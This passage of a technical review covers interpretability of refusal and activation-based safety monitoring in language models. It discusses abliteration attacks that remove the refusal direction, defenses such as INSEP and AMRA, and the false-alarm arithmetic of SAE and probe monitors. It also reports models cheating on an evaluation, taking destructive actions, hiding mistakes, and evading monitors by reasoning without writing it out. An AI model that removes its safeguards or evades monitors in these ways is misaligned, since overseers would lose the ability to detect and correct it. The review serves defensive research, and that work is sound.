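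Strengthening the refusal feature this much therefore affects more than refusal. This only partly answers the fragility argument, because the feature could still be a weak point, and these tests do not show what happens when it weakens. If refusal shares features with unrelated abilities, training that changes those abilities could accidentally disrupt refusal.

Steering is also less reliable than the best demonstrations suggest. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated some of Anthropic's work using openly available SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They could extract features and steer with them, but the results were sensitive to the layer, steering strength and context. They also had trouble telling apart features with similar themes, and concluded that current methods are often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

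This is a good reason not to rely on one strengthened feature as a safeguard. It is weaker evidence about whether the model's own decisions are fragile, because an ordinary decision does not depend on a researcher choosing the right layer and strength. Fragility is also not limited to the dominant feature, since Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that random directions can weaken refusal too.

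### Training refusal to survive a loss

Refusal may become concentrated because training examples are repetitive. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied this in a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. If every refusal in the training data begins with the same word, every example pushes the final activation toward that word, so the resulting changes point in much the same direction.

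Labunets measured how spread out the changes were by their stable rank. If *σ₁*, *σ₂* and so on are their sizes along perpendicular directions, largest first, then

*stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²*

Stable rank is 1 if everything lies along one direction and *n* if *n* directions are equally important. For the opening words, it is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common word, so 16 equally common openings give a stable rank of 16. In the released model, the differences between the activations for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

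Labunets fine-tuned versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first words across the refusals from 1 to 16. More varied openings spread the activations over more directions, and ablating one direction then reduced refusals by less. Labunets compared the versions when each first refused at least 60% of the questions, so differences in refusal rate are unlikely to explain the result. But this is one small model trained on very few prompts, and Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defense.

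In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on refusals that give a neutral overview of the topic, then decline, then explain the ethical reason. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests before and after removal of the refusal direction.

| Model | Standard refusals: intact, removed | Extended refusals: intact, removed | MMLU before and after the training |
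|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100%, 20.7% | 100%, 92.7% | 47.5, 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1%, 15.1% | 100%, 90.9% | 65.6, 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8%, 13.6% | 100%, 96.7% | 60.9, 59.6 |

The gains are large and the losses on MMLU are small. The models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and users would have to read longer refusals. However, the extended-refusal models were compared only with the original ones. Without a third group fine-tuned on the same prompts with short refusals, it is hard to know how much of the gain comes from the form of the refusal and how much from additional safety training.

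It is also uncertain whether the training worked by spreading refusal out. Abu Shairah and colleagues point out that removing the direction brought the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts closer together in the standard models than in the extended ones, which is true of the relative change. But in Llama 2, the remaining distance was larger in the standard model (83.3) than in the extended one (61.0). Only the extended model kept refusing, so distance alone can't explain the result.

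A different approach is to train the model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) ablates the direction at random during training. Updating the direction as the model changed produced unstable estimates, so the researchers calculated it once before training. Brugere and colleagues object that a model trained this way may be robust only to the loss of that particular estimate.

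They propose reducing the signal that makes the direction easy to find. Their method, INSEP, measures how well the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless requests:

*separability = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)*

The means and variances are those of the activations' components along the direction. Fine-tuning lowers this ratio. Shrinking all the activations would leave the ratio unchanged, so the model has to make the two groups overlap. The model is also trained on the original model's own refusals and ordinary answers, which preserves the original behavior.

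Brugere and colleagues compared seven defenses on eight open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each defense by multiplying three numbers: 1 minus the average harm across five attacks, the lowest of three reply-quality measures (coherence, directness and absence of over-refusal), and the fraction of its original MMLU score that the model kept.

| Defense | Average score |
|---|---|
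| INSEP | 0.799 |
| RR, which redirects harmful representations | 0.563 |
| ART, which trains refusal to survive the loss of a direction | 0.556 |
| No defense | 0.469 |
| ReFAT, which also trains refusal to survive the loss of a direction | 0.391 |
| AMRA, which disguises the refusal signal | 0.378 |

Every defense except INSEP did worse than no defense on at least one model. Some reduced harm by making the model less useful. LAT, which trains against disturbances to the activations, reduced harm to 0.003 in Llama-3.2-1B, but the model then refused 86% of harmless prompts. INSEP had a similar problem in Qwen2.5-7B when the training on ordinary answers was left out. Its score fell from 0.878 to 0.486, mostly because the replies became incoherent or evasive.

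INSEP's lead calls for some caution because its developers designed the comparison. Most of the attacks estimated the refusal direction from prompts much like those used in INSEP's training, and none optimized a new direction against the defended model.

### Inspecting a decision that is spread out

Making refusal harder to remove can also make it harder to study, because an auditor and an attacker may look for the same signal. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) introduces AMRA, which obscures the refusal signal by replacing the activations that lead to refusal with random substitutes, then adjusting later weights to preserve behavior. After the refusal direction was removed, refusal was 2.16 points higher with AMRA than without it in Llama-3-8B and 14.70 points higher in Gemma-2-9B, though Gemma also lost more ability. An auditor who did not know about the substitutes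 could easily conclude that the model had no clear refusal signal.

Brugere and colleagues measured how well directions in Llama-3.2-1B's activations separated harmful from harmless requests after INSEP training, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simplest readout, the difference-in-means direction, fell from 0.997 to 0.488, which is no better than chance. A direction that also accounted for how the activations normally vary still scored 0.999.

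An auditor who fitted the readout more carefully could therefore still tell which requests the model represented as harmful. But ablating the direction found by this better fit left harm at only 0.036. The defended model kept refusing without that direction, so the auditor still could not tell what caused the refusals.

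## Can dominant features be used to monitor a model?

A monitor can use any signal that is reliably stronger when something is wrong, even if that signal isn't the feature causing the harmful decision. SAE features can provide such signals, but a simple probe usually works better when researchers know what to detect and have labeled examples. SAE features are more useful for noticing problems that nobody had thought to label. With either tool, if the harm is rare, nearly all flags will be false alarms, even when the monitor is fairly accurate.

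### From a feature to an alarm

Researchers first have to choose a feature to monitor. They can run the model on examples of the harmful behavior and on similar harmless examples, then pick the feature that best separates the two sets. This is safer than going by a feature's label, which can be badly wrong, as with the "vehicle repair" feature that responded to heart valve replacements.

A feature has a separate strength at every token, so researchers also need a rule for turning many strengths into one score. If a transcript has *n* tokens and the feature's strengths are *z₁* to *zₙ*, two simple rules are

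*peak score = the largest of z₁, z₂, …, zₙ*

*average score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n*

The peak score catches a brief signal, but it produces more false alarms on longer transcripts. Suppose each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless reply of 1,000 tokens then has a 1% chance of setting off the alarm, and a harmless agent session of 100,000 tokens has a 63% chance. The average score can miss a brief signal. If the feature reaches a strength of 20 for only 50 tokens in a session of that length, the average rises by 0.01. One compromise is to average over short stretches of text and use the highest of those averages.

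In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared such rules while building detectors for harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Taking the peak over the whole prompt generally worked best, but reading only the marker that closes the user's turn worked about as well. They suspect the model gathers information about harm at that marker. An agent can start doing something harmful at any point in a long session, so a monitor for agents couldn't rely on a single position.

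To set the threshold, researchers score a large set of harmless transcripts. If they set the threshold just above 99% of those scores, the alarm will go off on about 1% of similar transcripts. Lower rates take much more data to confirm. Even if 10,000 harmless transcripts produced no false alarms, researchers could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 0.03%.

Finally, a person or an automated system has to act on the flags. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring describes two responses, automated safeguards and human review. Anthropic uses an automated response in Claude Fable 5. When one of the model's safety classifiers detects a sensitive topic in cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's apps pass the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. If the flag was a mistake, the user usually just gets a somewhat weaker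 answer. The same response would suit an alarm based on a feature.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. A million actions would include 100 harmful ones, and the monitor would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions. Reviewers would have to look at about 112 flagged actions for every harmful one they found.

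If *p* is the fraction of actions that are harmful, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

*fraction of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)*

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would increase the share of flags that are correct only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

A benchmark can easily hide this problem. If half the actions in a test set are harmful, 98.9% of the same monitor's flags will be right.

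A second monitor can help a great deal, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a slower monitor examines the flagged actions and keeps the flag on 95% of the harmful ones. The table compares two versions. One keeps the flag on 1% of the harmless actions, while the other keeps it on 30% because it makes many of the same mistakes as the first monitor.

| Stage | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Flags that are right |
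|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 999,900 | — |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged, different mistakes | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| Still flagged, similar mistakes | 86 | 3,000 | 2.8% |

This is a good reason to combine monitors that work in different ways, such as one that reads activations and one that reads text. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024, that developers could add classifiers for bioweapons content to fine-tuning and system prompts because the classifiers might fail in different cases.

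### Features that miss their own concept

Reading the passages that activate a feature doesn't reveal which relevant passages fail to activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) estimates how often this happens. A feature's sensitivity is the chance that it activates on text similar to its usual examples.

For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated the feature and had it write ten new passages with the same property. They then counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. They tested 2,061 features from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that has about a million features, and most scored well. But of the 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth.

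Poorly written passages could have produced the same result, so Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the originals without knowing where each came from. The reviewers judged that 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a feature were indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it.

One known cause is feature absorption. SAE training favors using fewer features, so a broad math feature may stay inactive on a passage about algebra when a narrower algebra feature is active. An alarm based on a broad feature for harmful requests could miss any kind of harm that has its own feature. Researchers could add the narrower features to the alarm, but each one would add false alarms. Ten features that each flag a different 0.1% of harmless actions would together flag 1%.

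Wider SAEs don't solve the problem, since their average sensitivity was lower. The results also leave out nearly four fifths of the features Tian and colleagues sampled, because those features were too rare or stopped responding when their own examples were shortened. Features for rare kinds of harm, which a monitor might need most, could easily be among those left out.

### Features compared with probes

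A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and flags the text if the result is high enough. An SAE's encoder also starts with a weighted sum for each feature, so a single feature is not a more sophisticated detector than a probe. But a probe learns its weights from labeled examples of what it should detect, while an SAE learns them by reconstructing activations in general, so a probe should do better on examples like those in its training data.

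Smith and colleagues expected detectors based on a few meaningful features to have an advantage on unfamiliar examples, because they would have less opportunity to learn accidental cues. To test this, they trained detectors on harmful requests and ordinary instructions, and added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. They also included prompts that contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. They labeled a harmful request as harmful even if its jailbreak would have succeeded. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks.

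The linear probe was nearly perfect even on these unfamiliar prompts, and the best single SAE feature did worse. Training the SAE further on chat transcripts improved the best feature, in some cases almost to the level of the probe. Detectors that combined several features did nearly as well as the probe on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

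The SAE also helped the researchers notice that their harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Without that discovery, the probe might have learned to detect brackets instead of harm.

Other comparisons had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that probes based on SAE features occasionally beat standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. SAEs also seemed promising for finding accidental cues and poor-quality data, until the researchers got similar results with simpler tools. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs". Anthropic's 2024 work on bioweapons classifiers found a few situations where features had an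 advantage, but it described raw activations as a strong baseline and noted that features add considerable complexity.

Researchers disagree about what these results show. In a comment on the DeepMind post, Sam Marks argues that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts won't necessarily generalize better. Marks would find it fairer to test whether people can improve a classifier by inspecting its features and excluding the irrelevant ones. Another commenter suggests that the SAE may have found the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the benchmark's. If so, a better test would be to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. A monitor for dangerous requests should use a human definition of harm, but a monitor for a model that is about to misbehave may work better if it uses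 the model's own concepts.

Marks also sees a role for interpretability where labels are hard to obtain. A model that outputs what it represents as true and a model that outputs what the user believes will give the same answer whenever the user's belief matches what the first model represents as true. To train a probe to distinguish the two models, researchers need cases where their answers differ, and need to know which model is which. Someone who replied to Marks doubted that this would be a problem in practice if researchers put enough effort into creating the data.

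The DeepMind team decided in 2025 to give basic SAE research a lower priority, partly because of its own results. Other groups had also reported disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and there were few clear cases where SAEs beat simpler methods on a practical task. Later that year, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had spent much of 2024 improving measures such as reconstruction error without learning whether SAEs were useful. They still regard SAEs as a powerful way to discover unexpected things inside a model, but they recommend building a dataset instead when researchers already know what to look for.

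A test dataset can also make a monitor look better than it is. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark full of admissions and still miss strategic deception.

### Neurons as detectors

Monitoring a model through individual neurons requires neither a trained dictionary nor labeled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether individual neurons could be used to detect harmful text in open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and their effects on the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually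 less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, may help explain why neurons were better at steering than at detection. It reports that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once (in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases), but can add the same concept in very different contexts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's effect is easy to describe, but a monitor that used it to detect hacking would also flag questions about the Bible.

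### Checking a model during training

Monitors can also check whether a model as a whole has changed. This is easier than judging one action, because researchers can average over many prompts. Suppose bad training raises a feature's average strength by a fifth of the standard deviation between prompts. An alarm set to flag 1% of prompts before training would then flag 1.7%, so a flag on one prompt would be weak evidence of the change. But in an average over 400 prompts, the random error is only a twentieth of that standard deviation, so the change is four times as large as the error and easy to detect.

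The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o is useful for monitoring because its activation can rise in a model that gives no misaligned answers in testing. A developer who saw the rise could inspect the training data before any bad behavior appeared.

The experiments did not show that a model with a raised reading is more likely to become misaligned later, so the case for using the feature as an early warning is incomplete. The reading can also stay high after misalignment has almost disappeared, and the feature misses some misaligned models. A high reading is a good reason to investigate, but a normal one doesn't show that a model is safe.

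Researchers can check for changes without choosing a feature in advance. Anthropic found the features for fake or fictional content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by looking for the features that had grown most during training. A monitor for a known harm would not have revealed them.

Anthropic automatically monitored Claude Mythos 5's internal activations for things the model might not put into words, including recognition of its own misbehavior, awareness of being tested or graded, negative reactions, and motives for stopping a task early. Anthropic's analyses indicate that when the model took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, it internally represented them as transgressive. Someone reading only its written output could have mistaken such an action for an innocent error.

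False alarms matter much less in this kind of screening than in live monitoring, because reviewers can rank transcripts by score and read only the top few hundred. Even if most of those are harmless, a few real cases can reveal a problem that the developer can then look for elsewhere.

### Causes and warning signs

A feature can be essential to a harmful action and still be a poor way to detect it. Suppose an agent sometimes deletes log files to hide a mistake. The table describes two hypothetical features.

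| Feature | Active during harmful deletions | Active during harmless actions | Effect of ablation on harmful deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a command | 100% | 60% | They stop |
| Hiding a mistake | 90% | 0.5% | None |

The agent can't delete anything without running a command, so the first feature is necessary. But it is active in most of the agent's ordinary work, so an alarm based on it would go off constantly. The second feature is a much better detector, even though it causes nothing. It may reflect a decision that other parts of the model have already made, like the Qwen feature that predicted whether the model would resist a false claim about local customs but had almost no effect on its answers.

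Probes have the same limitation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists as one of the field's problems that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. A commenter on the DeepMind post describes earlier experiments in which probes classified well but steering or ablating along their directions did not work, while difference-in-means directions were good for both classification and intervention. In the experiments on sentiment in GPT-2, however, the two kinds of direction were almost identical.

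Causal evidence can still help design an alarm. If a harmful action is impossible without a certain feature, an alarm with a low enough threshold on that feature will never miss the action. It can still raise false alarms unless the harm follows whenever the feature exceeds the threshold. If a feature only accompanies the harmful action, the model might take that action in another situation without activating the feature. A model trained against a monitor may also learn to stop triggering it without giving up the behavior.

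### Written descriptions of activations

Some internal states are hard to recognize from a list of active features. Suppose a monitor finds features for authorization, forgery and continuing a task. The model may represent the user's authorization as forged and be continuing anyway, or it may have ruled out forgery and continued for that reason. The monitor should raise an alarm only in the first case, but the same three features could be active in both.

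A natural language autoencoder can express the difference in words. Like an SAE, it encodes the activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the encoding is a short written description instead of a list of feature strengths. Training rewards descriptions that contain enough information to rebuild the activation accurately. According to Bleeding Edge AI's *Anthropic Read Claude's Mind to Fix a Production Bug* (2026), Anthropic used the technique to catch a version of Claude cheating on an evaluation and to diagnose a bug in the language of its output.

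Because the descriptions are ordinary text, another language model can check them for suspicious content without a separate detector for every kind of harm. But they include some invented details, and fluent writing can make them seem more trustworthy than they are. A description can be good enough to rebuild most of an activation and still be wrong about an important detail. Writing descriptions also takes far more computation than reading one feature, so a developer might use a feature or probe to choose which activations to describe.

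The need for internal monitors is growing because models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic and others worry about models doing more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

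Anthropic already monitors internal activations in production, but Lindsey writes in the December 2026 update that these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
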